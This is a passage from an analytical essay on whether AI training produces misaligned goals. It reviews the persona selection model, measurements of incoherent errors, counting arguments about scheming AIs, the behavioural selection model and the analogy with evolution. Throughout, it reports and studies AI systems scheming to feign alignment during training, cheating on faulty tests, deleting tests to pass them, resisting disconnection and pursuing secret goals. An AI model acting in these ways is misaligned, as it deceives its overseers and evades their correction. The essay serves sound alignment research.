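In 2022 a writer using the name janus proposed calling such a network a simulator, to distinguish it from the characters it simulates. A simulator can produce a murderer's words without wanting anybody dead, just as a novelist can. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credit janus and several others with the idea and apply it to finished AI assistants. According to them, the first stage of training teaches the network to portray a huge range of personas, and post-training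 then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is mainly talking to the Assistant.

The model predicts the effect of a training example by considering what sort of character would give that response to that input. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a person who adds security flaws to someone's code without being asked is probably malicious or careless in other ways, whereas a person who does so on request is only following instructions. This matches the results on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code can make a language model malicious in unrelated conversations, but not if the prompts ask for insecure code.

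Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no reason to train. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told it to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. More likely, the network represented the character as an AI and supplied the kind of secret that an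 AI in a story would have.

They also cite studies of the networks' internal activity. One found a pattern that separates assistant-like characters from others. The pattern existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. The *persona selection model*, Anthropic's short public statement of the theory, makes the bolder claim that Anthropic's staff would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like even if they tried.

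If post-training selects a persona rather than building a goal from nothing, the argument for premises 2 and 3 changes. Many goals would still fit the training data, but training would favour those of a recognisable character, and helpful, decent characters are common in human writing. The intended goal would therefore start with an advantage. Errors should also take the form of familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a goal that looks pointless to humans.

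A familiar error can still be severe. Much fiction about AI features machines that turn on people, and a model that learns it is an AI may draw on those characters. Some traits that developers want are also rare in stories. Few characters are comfortable with being switched off or altered, which is roughly what corrigibility requires. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data. They cite an experiment in which extra descriptions of good AI behaviour made the finished assistant behave better, and extra descriptions of bad behaviour made it worse.

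Some behaviour does not resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that the equation was correct, told the user that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor execution, as when a novelist writing an expert character gets a fact wrong. This is plausible for slips in arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour confirms the theory and all other behaviour counts as poor execution, the theory rules out very little. A better test would be whether a system competently pursues, over a long period, something that no character in its training data would want.

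Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates pursue goals. At the other, the network is an alien agent, which they call a "shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction, and it plays the Assistant only while this suits its own ends. Between these extremes, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching personas. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then steer towards engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

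One of their experiments counts against the idea of a purely neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads meaning a probability question about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They then had the model continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The same bias appeared across 50 variations, while the version of the model from before post-training typically put both outcomes near 50%. So post-training had changed more than the text the model writes for the Assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the network writes, which would be consistent with the persona model, but the result would also fit a network that had acquired preferences of its own.

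Long reinforcement learning is the most likely way for the persona model to become less accurate. AlphaZero started from random weights and became superhuman at chess and Go without imitating human games, so reinforcement learning can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without a persona. Marks and colleagues argue that a language model will usually reuse the personas it has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But they expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of goal pursuit more opportunity to develop, especially if the tasks were unlike anything people are described doing in text, such as running factories from raw sensor readings. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming a worse guide, though they did not measure this.

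### Failures that serve no goal

Shards and personas both explain bad behaviour by something that the system, or a character it portrays, tends to want. Much of what goes wrong with current systems looks more like confusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

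$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. An incoherence of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a value near 1 means almost all its error comes from variance.

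Suppose two models each try a programming task 30 times. The task has a single test, so each attempt scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and a model's error is the average squared distance of its scores from 1. The first model never passes, so its error is 1, all of it is bias, and its incoherence is 0. The second passes 27 times, so its average score is 0.9, its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its incoherence is 0.9. The second model is far better at the task but far more "incoherent", because incoherence is only the share of the remaining error that comes from variance.

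The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or software problems by how many actions it took, and found that incoherence increased with length for every model. On the software problems, the incoherence of OpenAI's o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest, while that of o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might explain the increase. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts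 were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

The effect of model size was more mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

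Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on whether a system can be good at optimising for the wrong goal. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that larger networks improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. A large system of this kind would be more likely to pursue the right goal clumsily than the wrong goal skilfully. But the networks were tiny, and their training data always pointed to the true lowest point, so they had no opportunity to learn a competing goal.

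Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that they are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also argue on theoretical grounds that systems that optimise one fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all the systems a network could implement. But training does find systems that write working programs, which are also a tiny fraction of the possible systems.

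A more basic difficulty is that a system's variance on test questions may not reveal its goals. A chess player might choose different moves if she replayed a position, but she would still be trying to win every time. Similarly, a system could vary in its answers about chemistry while steadily pursuing some aim across thousands of tasks. The measure also doesn't distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones. A system that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten would have an incoherence of 0.9, the same as an honest system that made mistakes as often. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply have learned a false fact, rather than be pursuing a goal.

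The safety questions are more relevant. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a strong, stable wish to keep running. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its answers were among the most variable in the set, and it shows only what the model said it would do.

They caution that their results may not extend to faulty training objectives. They picked tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training objectives for these tasks had no serious faults. They divide bias into a part due to inner misalignment and a part due to outer misalignment. If the objective is faulty, they worry that the outer part would come to account for most of the error, because variance and the inner part should both shrink as models improve. A system could then fail consistently by doing what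 the faulty objective rewarded.

Developers also have ways to reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions are hard to undo, but customers will pay for reliability, so developers have a strong incentive to find other methods. The leading models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. If newer systems behave consistently on long tasks, or if they keep failing in the same direction, this view of AI systems will be less plausible.

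### Choosing between the models

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when it makes sense to describe something as having goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting its behaviour. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

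Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it reliably predicts a lot of behaviour that would be much harder to predict in any other way. A thermostat technically qualifies, but talking about its desires adds almost nothing to a description of the switch. Dennett's test is similar to comparing program lengths, which favoured treating a chess program, but not a twitching robot, as trying to achieve something. Applied to AI systems, the test means using whichever model predicts the most about new situations from the fewest assumptions.

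Suppose a coding assistant faces, for the first time, a job in which the quickest way to pass the tests is to delete them, and it does so. If it is a utility maximiser, it should pursue the same goal in tasks unrelated to code, and resist anyone who would change that goal. If it is a bundle of drives, it should cheat again in situations that resemble those where cheating earned reward, and perhaps nowhere else. If it is a persona, it should behave like the sort of character who deletes the tests, and so cut corners or lie in ordinary conversation too. If its failures serve no goal, running the job another 30 times should give mixed results, with no pattern that carries over to other tasks.

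The models also differ in how much they need to specify. A utility function can be short, whereas a bundle of drives needs a list of the drives and what triggers each one. The persona model can predict a lot from a short description, because people already know a lot about how different sorts of people behave. A single figure for randomness is even simpler, but it predicts only that the results will vary, not what they will be. For today's chat assistants, the persona model probably offers the best balance of simplicity and predictive power. It is less clearly the best for a system whose skills come mostly from long reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring.

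More than one of these models can be true at once. A persona could be a single-minded schemer, and any of the systems could be noisy. A model that predicts well now may also fail later. A decent character and an alien agent that imitates one would lead to the same predictions until the imitation stopped being useful to the agent, so Dennett's test cannot distinguish them by behaviour before then. The argument from training to catastrophe depends on a model that still predicts well for systems much more powerful than any tested so far, and the models have different consequences for the argument's middle three premises.

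| Model | Premise 2: training does not settle the goals | Premise 3: the goals will differ from the intended ones | Premise 4: strong optimisation for slightly wrong values destroys most of what people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | True if many utility functions fit the same training behaviour | Likely, unless the training method favours the intended goal | Applies fully, because one goal governs every choice |
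| Bundle of drives | Partly true: the history of rewards shapes the drives, but many mixtures would fit | Likely in part, because drives form around whatever accompanied reward | Applies less while several drives share control, and more if they settle on one scale |
| Predictor that portrays characters | Weaker, because training mostly selects among characters already learned | Uncertain: decent characters are common, but so are fictional AI villains | Depends on the character and on how hard it optimises |
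| Failures that serve no goal | Matters little for failures that are mostly random | Mostly false of random errors, but a faulty training objective could still cause consistent ones | Rarely applies, because an inconsistent system optimises weakly, though it can still cause accidents |

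## Predicting learned goals from how training works

Judging premises 2 and 3 requires predicting which goals training will produce, ideally before anyone builds a system too powerful to retrain. The training procedure provides some clues, even without evidence of how trained systems behave.

### Why many goals fit the same training

As in the maze with the red doors, training can favour one goal over another only in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Suppose a shop trains a robot to sell its oldest milk first, and scores it by checking the date on each carton it picks. The oldest carton is at the front of the shelf unless somebody has stacked the shelf wrongly, which happens one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, a robot that aims for the oldest carton and one that aims for the front carton will make the same choice.

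If training consists of $n$ independent situations, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in a fraction $q$ of all situations, the probability that training contains no case that separates them is

$$(1-q)^n, \qquad \text{which here is} \quad 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

So after a thousand situations, the chance that the two robots have identical scores is 37%. After ten thousand, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. But if the goals differ only in situations that training cannot contain, $q$ is zero and the chance is 1 for every $n$, so more data cannot distinguish the robots.

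The situation that matters most to the argument about catastrophe, in which a powerful system has a real chance to take control, may be of this kind. Developers cannot safely create that situation to see what the system does. They can stage a fake chance, but a system that recognises the fake has a reason to behave well whatever its goal.

This supports premise 2, but not yet premise 3, because training may still favour the intended goal.

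### The counting argument

One way to get from premise 2 to premise 3 is to count the goals that fit. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a version of this argument about schemers, his term for systems that do well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues call much the same behaviour "deceptive alignment".

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, provided that it cares about what happens after training. Whether it wants to maximize paperclips, staples or happy people over all of time, it has the same reason to collect gold coins now, if doing so keeps its goal intact and gains it influence.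 So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers. By this argument, other things being equal, we should expect the training algorithm to select a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet people build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He also imagines Bob, who lives in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know where Bob ate, the ratio is some reason to guess Chinese, but he may like Mexican food better. Similarly, a training algorithm may favour non-schemers as a class, even if there are few of them.

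Training might still produce a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber the others. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of training can at least halve the number of goals still in contention. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the majority, and he was told informally that training a very large network might take more than a million. But if schemers and non-schemers behave identically in training, they get the same score, and the algorithm can't use it to eliminate the schemers, however many steps it takes. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if scheming has some disadvantage in training. One likely disadvantage is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, since it must work out that it should do what training rewards and keep checking for a chance to stop.

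Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser argument, which he calls the "hazy counting argument" and admits is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them all, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. His overall estimate of the chance of scheming is about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human system on varied, long, real-world tasks, and that the system pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

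### The comparison with memorisation

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, replied in February 2024 with AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that has learned a general pattern must give particular answers to new problems, whereas one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

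Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training data contained only 992 problems. About $10^{430,096,561}$ of the possible assignments get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get most other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they have not seen.

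Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad assignments, citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside their main training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples. The bad networks had weights quite close to those of the good one, so ordinary training had passed near many bad networks and ended at a better one.

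Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we assign every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. This works for dice, but only because people make dice to land evenly. If we apply the principle to the possibilities "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random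 from the area of the circle. All three methods fit the word "random" equally well. Likewise, the share of possible AI systems with friendly goals depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

A commenter on the post objected that almost any reasonable way of dividing up possible minds would leave friendly goals a tiny share. The reply was an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but selecting creatures for how well they move on land can reliably produce legs. The share of possible minds that are friendly is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce until we know what training selects for.

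### What to count, and how to weight it

Evan Hubinger and others answered Belrose and Pope by counting settings of a network's weights instead of behaviours. They did so because a training algorithm searches through settings, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a computer stores a network's weights as a string of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1, and some behaviour requires particular values for $k$ of them. The other bits can take any values, so $2^{n-k}$ strings produce the behaviour. A behaviour that requires particular values for ten fewer bits therefore has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many strings.

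To memorise 992 sums, a network has to fix about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,000 in all. If a general method of addition takes, say, 1,000 bits, the settings that implement it outnumber the memorising settings by a factor of about $2^{13,000}$, even though the memorising settings include every possible way of getting the other sums wrong. So counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

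A count over settings can still favour schemers, because a schemer works out the right answers as an honest system does, rather than memorising them, but gives them for a different reason. In a comment on the AI Optimists essay, Byrnes compares two specifications, "the goal is" and "the goal is helpfulness". The first is shorter, and whatever random bits come next will complete it with a random goal. If most goals give a system a reason to comply during training, this random goal probably does too, and it is probably not the intended one. In this form, the counting argument is the same as the argument that training prefers simple solutions, and the comparison with memorisation does not refute it.

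The schemer may be only slightly simpler. Carlsmith points out that any capable system needs to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, whether or not it cares about them. The schemer therefore saves only the extra information needed to direct its planning at a complicated concept rather than a simple one. If a system has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each a separate label. If one weight stores one bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights.

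Whether this small advantage matters depends on why training prefers simple solutions. If it does so only because spare weights can do other useful work, saving 50 weights out of a trillion hardly matters. But if the algorithm selects a solution with probability proportional to the number of strings that implement it, each bit saved doubles the odds, and 50 bits multiply them by about $10^{15}$. Any extra machinery that scheming requires would lower its odds by the same rule, so 60 bits of it would more than cancel the advantage. Byrnes replies that anyone asking about powerful systems already assumes that they can plan and deceive. But a system could have those abilities without using them on every task, and Byrnes agrees that deception takes more computation, because the system has to track both the truth and its story.

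Some evidence suggests that networks favour simple solutions. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, who reports that networks with randomly set weights are more likely to implement simple functions than complex ones. But this concerns the relation between inputs and outputs, where a preference for simplicity helps because patterns in the world are often simple. That explanation does not carry over to goals, because goals are not guesses about the world. A very strong preference for simple goals would also imply that a system trained only to collect gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest goal. Carlsmith doubts this. If concepts that were prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal would be easier to learn too.

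Belrose and Pope think the known inductive biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little with small changes in input, whereas a schemer has to behave very differently when a subtle cue reveals a real chance to escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that scheming will arise, but it can't justify so low a figure on its own, because language models already respond differently to small changes in wording that change the meaning.

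They also question whether a goal inside a system would explain the system's behavior. They imagine a hospital's planning system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each with a program trained to predict lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. Its internal goal is to avoid lawsuits. Yet searching through more plans probably wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling operations, but to plans that the program wrongly scores as low-risk, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the theatre and never operate. This is plausible for a program that scores plans by their resemblance to past cases, but less so for a system that predicts the consequences of its plans and compares them, which is the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

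### Motives that training selects

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which compares motives by their effects during training instead of counting them. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, training strengthens the patterns of computation that lead to reward, as in Turner's argument, and those patterns are then more likely to influence the system after its release. To predict a system's motives, we should therefore look for patterns that help preserve themselves through their effects in training.

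The follow-up describes three kinds of motive that do well by this test. The first is a desire for reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake. The second is the schemer's desire for influence after release, as a means to some other goal. The third is a "kludge", a mixture of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user or writing the expected answers into a program. A kludge resembles the bundle of drives that shard theory predicts. If there is one best way to score well, systems with any of these motives will behave that way in training, including by cheating when that raises their score.

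This list omits systems that want the outcome their developers intended, but the model implies that when tests are faulty, selection favours systems that cheat over these. Suppose developers train systems on 1,000 programming tasks, and 20 of the automatic tests reject correct programs and accept a cheat. A system that wants working programs passes 980 tests. A system that wants reward passes all 1,000 by cheating on the faulty 20, and so does a schemer, because it wants to keep training from changing its goal.

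If the developers repair the 20 tests, all three systems pass every test, so the score no longer favours any of them. The result then depends on inductive bias, any extra reasoning a motive requires, and which motive appeared first. Carlsmith uses "training saint" for a system whose goal is exactly what the training objective rewards. Such a system is safe only if the objective is right, since one trained on the faulty tests would aim for programs that pass faulty tests.

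| What the system wants | Training when the scoring is right | Training when the scoring rewards cheating | After release, if nobody can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended outcome | Scores well | Loses to systems that cheat | Keeps pursuing the intended outcome |
| Reward | Scores well | Cheats and scores well | May take control of whatever produces the reward |
| Influence later | Scores well, but needs extra reasoning | Cheats and scores well | Pursues its own goal |

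The order of events matters because a system cannot scheme until it understands that it is in training. Before then, as Carlsmith notes, training penalises any goal that leads the system to give up reward. This should favour motives that are closely tied to the rewarded work. But a system might acquire a long-term goal that doesn't lower its score, and start scheming once it learns enough to see that scheming would serve that goal. Alternatively, turning the system into a schemer might be the easiest remaining way for the algorithm to improve its score once the system understands training. This second route would require a series of small changes to the weights that each raise the score, and it isn't clear that such a series exists.

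Scheming may not protect a goal. Training keeps adjusting a system's weights after it starts scheming, and if the goal is a set of intertwined habits rather than a separate component, those adjustments may change the goal anyway. A system that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

The behavioural selection model also leaves out how a system's reflection on its own motives might change them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that this omission is important and that reflection might be the main cause of AI systems' motives. It compares reflection with human culture, which has shaped people's aims in ways that selection in their ancestors' environment does not explain. AI systems that share memories and learn after release could change similarly.

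### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

A child who is punished for stealing could learn never to steal, or only to avoid getting caught. Most children acquire at least some real aversion to stealing. In an online conversation that followed the MIRI exchanges of late 2021, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Yudkowsky why he expected a trained AI system to learn only to avoid getting caught, and to steal once it was too powerful to punish.

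Yudkowsky answered that a child's upbringing, including punishment, sets off a response that depends on machinery humans are born with, rather than putting morality into the child. He compared this to an animal growing thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur, and an animal of another species might not respond to it at all. He estimated that the part of the human genome that wires the brain holds about 7.5 megabytes. He argued that evolution had to fit anything innate about dealing with other people into that space, mostly by reusing existing parts. A training algorithm that adjusts a huge network doesn't have that limit or history, so he saw no reason for it to produce the same response.

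Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old might try both rules and find that "don't steal if you'll get caught" works badly, because he keeps getting caught when he thinks he won't. He settles on never stealing and doesn't revisit the question when he is older and cleverer.

Some invented numbers show when this would work. Suppose a thief gains 1 point for a successful theft and loses 9 for a punished one. If he steals whenever he expects to get away with it, he comes out ahead only if he is right more than nine times in ten. A child who is right half the time loses an average of 4 points per theft, so he does better by never stealing. A cleverer thief who is right 95% of the time gains an average of 0.5. Training would therefore favour the honest rule while a system is too weak to predict when it will be caught, and the dishonest rule once it can predict this well enough,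 unless the honest rule has become firmly established by then or the developers have become better at catching dishonesty.

Yudkowsky rejected this explanation in the case of stealing, because experiments suggest that people have a special ability to detect cheats. But he accepted that something similar could happen elsewhere. A child might learn never to press a red button, and so never discover that pressing it is fine if he also presses a blue one.

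His case shows that punishing an AI system need not have the effect it has on a child, but not that the system will learn only to avoid getting caught. If the persona model is right, a language model has learned from human writing what honest people are like before anyone rewards or punishes it. That knowledge could partly substitute for a child's innate machinery, though the model could equally well have learned what successful thieves are like.

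Alexander and Yudkowsky also discussed a system trained to play the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky expected this to go well, even with a system of general human-level ability, if the system faced the same situations in training as in use, couldn't do serious damage while training, and had a training objective that captured everything its developers wanted. Any tendency that hurt its play would then show up in training, and the algorithm could remove it.

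This is surprisingly close to what Belrose and Pope say. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, when the two nearly always coincide. They answer that it makes no difference, because a frog that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aiming at the right thing "in every sense that matters in practice". Yudkowsky could agree about the frog, but he thinks a powerful AI system will meet situations unlike any in its training, and that its behaviour in those will decide the outcome.

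### What these methods can predict

Under the behavioural selection model, if the scoring rewards cheating often enough to matter, motives that lead to cheating should do better than a sincere wish for the intended outcome. This gives premise 3 some support for systems trained in that way. If the scoring is right, behavioural selection gives no ranking of motives that lead to the same behaviour, but it can still help identify changes to training that might favour some of them over others. Carlsmith suggests using shorter tasks, putting systems under time pressure so that extra reasoning is a greater disadvantage, and searching hard for bad behaviour before a system understands that it is in training.

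None of the methods yields a reliable probability that the learned goal will diverge from the intended one. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of scheming, 25%, is at least 250 times Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, although both sides know that many goals could lead to scheming. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about inductive bias, which nobody yet understands well enough to say how much weight each goal should get in a count. A system can also have the wrong goal without scheming, so the probability of divergence should be at least as high as that of scheming, and could be very high even if scheming has only a 0.1% chance.

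The weak prediction, that a learned goal will differ from the intended one in some situation, is much more likely to be true. If the argument requires a larger error, its defenders need evidence from outside the training procedure, either from trained systems or from another case where selection has produced minds with goals.

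## What the evolution of human desires shows

Natural selection has already produced minds with goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it as their main example of what training might do. They make the comparison in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the chapter as a warning against assuming that continually selecting for friendly AI systems will produce friendly ones.

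### The analogy and its parts

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that it passes on, counting those it helps its relatives to pass on. Natural selection favours genes that raise this number. Early humans who enjoyed sweet, fatty and salty food ate better and left more descendants, who enjoy those tastes too. But hardly anyone wants to maximise their genetic fitness. People have invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy, and birth control, which lets them have sex without having children.

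Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as concluding that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it. Soares gave a similar account on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, so the gap between what they pursued and what helped them was small, but it became large when they learned to make Oreos and Doritos.

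The analogy matches four things in human evolution with four things in AI.

| Part | Human evolution | Training an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The loss or reward |
| Training process | Natural selection among genomes | An algorithm that adjusts the network's weights |
| Learned goal | Sweet food, sex and the many other things people want | Whatever the trained system tends to bring about |
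| New environment | A world with food factories and contraceptives | A world in which the system has new powers and technology |

Sucralose and birth control are evidence that human desires diverged from what selection favoured, because people use them to get what they want without the effect that made wanting it useful. Ice cream supplies plenty of energy, so liking it is not obviously such a divergence. In the argument, it illustrates how hard it would have been to predict exactly what people would want. The book makes both claims about AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes its claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match human ones, however developers train it.

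### Does natural selection resemble training?

Quintin Pope objects to the second row of the table. He thinks the human genome corresponds to the code that sets up a training run, because it determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The connections between brain cells correspond to the network's weights, because they hold what a person has learned. Natural selection acts on the genome and has hardly any direct influence on those connections, which each child has to form from scratch.

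Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which discusses predictions about AI systems' abilities, describes the AI equivalent of evolution. A developer would train a network from scratch for billions of steps, make one adjustment to the training procedure, delete the network and start again, which nobody does in practice.

If Pope is right, the difference between ancient and modern people is weak evidence about how a trained system behaves in new surroundings. A robot trained in a kitchen and then moved to a garden is still the same learner, while a person born today is a different learner from her ancestors and has had different experiences to learn from since birth. Two learners with different experiences usually differ more than one learner does between two places, so the comparison with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

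On this account, the genome builds circuits that respond to sugar and fat with a reward, so someone who eats ice cream becomes more likely to seek it out. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this may be difficult, since modern methods often use a learned reward function whose details nobody knows.

His explanation works less well for birth control. A woman who wants sex but not a child can decide to take a contraceptive pill when she first hears of it, before it has rewarded her. She needs no new training, because she already has the desires and now has a new way to satisfy them. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from an AI system that gains new powers, so birth control is a better example for their argument than ice cream.

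Pope has another objection that does apply to birth control. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that valued it. He compares instilling that value to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape its fuselage before take-off and don't know where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, learns about human values from its training text, so further training can connect its behaviour to them. But *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a model can represent human welfare without that concept being connected to its motives.

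Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difference between genomes and weights in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the book's companion site. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which hold around 750 megabytes of data. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over a thousand times as much.

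They think this makes a good outcome less likely, much as Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Alexander about stealing. Their example is friendship. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler solution. A large network has less need of that shortcut. They also doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it ran again from the jellyfish stage, let alone that a different process would.

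This is a reasonable argument against expecting AI to acquire human kindness by the same route. But it also weakens the argument from ice cream. If evolution differs so much from AI training that its good results would not carry over to AI, its bad results may not either. This leaves the more general lesson that the goals a process produces depend on details that are hard to know in advance.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, prefer to compare training with how a person learns over a lifetime, because both processes directly change the network that controls behaviour. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest, they argue, we can predict with some confidence that the child will come to think so too. But Yudkowsky thinks upbringing works only because the child has a human brain.

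In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that the learning a person does over a lifetime is also a poor match for AI training. An AI model is trained first and then used, whereas people seem to learn all the time. The model is trained on several orders of magnitude more text than a person with similar command of language has read, and people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples.

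The best comparison therefore depends on the question. Lifetime learning is the better guide to how directly training shapes a system's values, but inner misalignment can occur there too. Turner's example of refusing a drug suggests that a person's goals can differ from what their reward circuits respond to. Those goals are usually recognisable, though, and parents can often roughly predict them.

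### What developers can do that evolution could not

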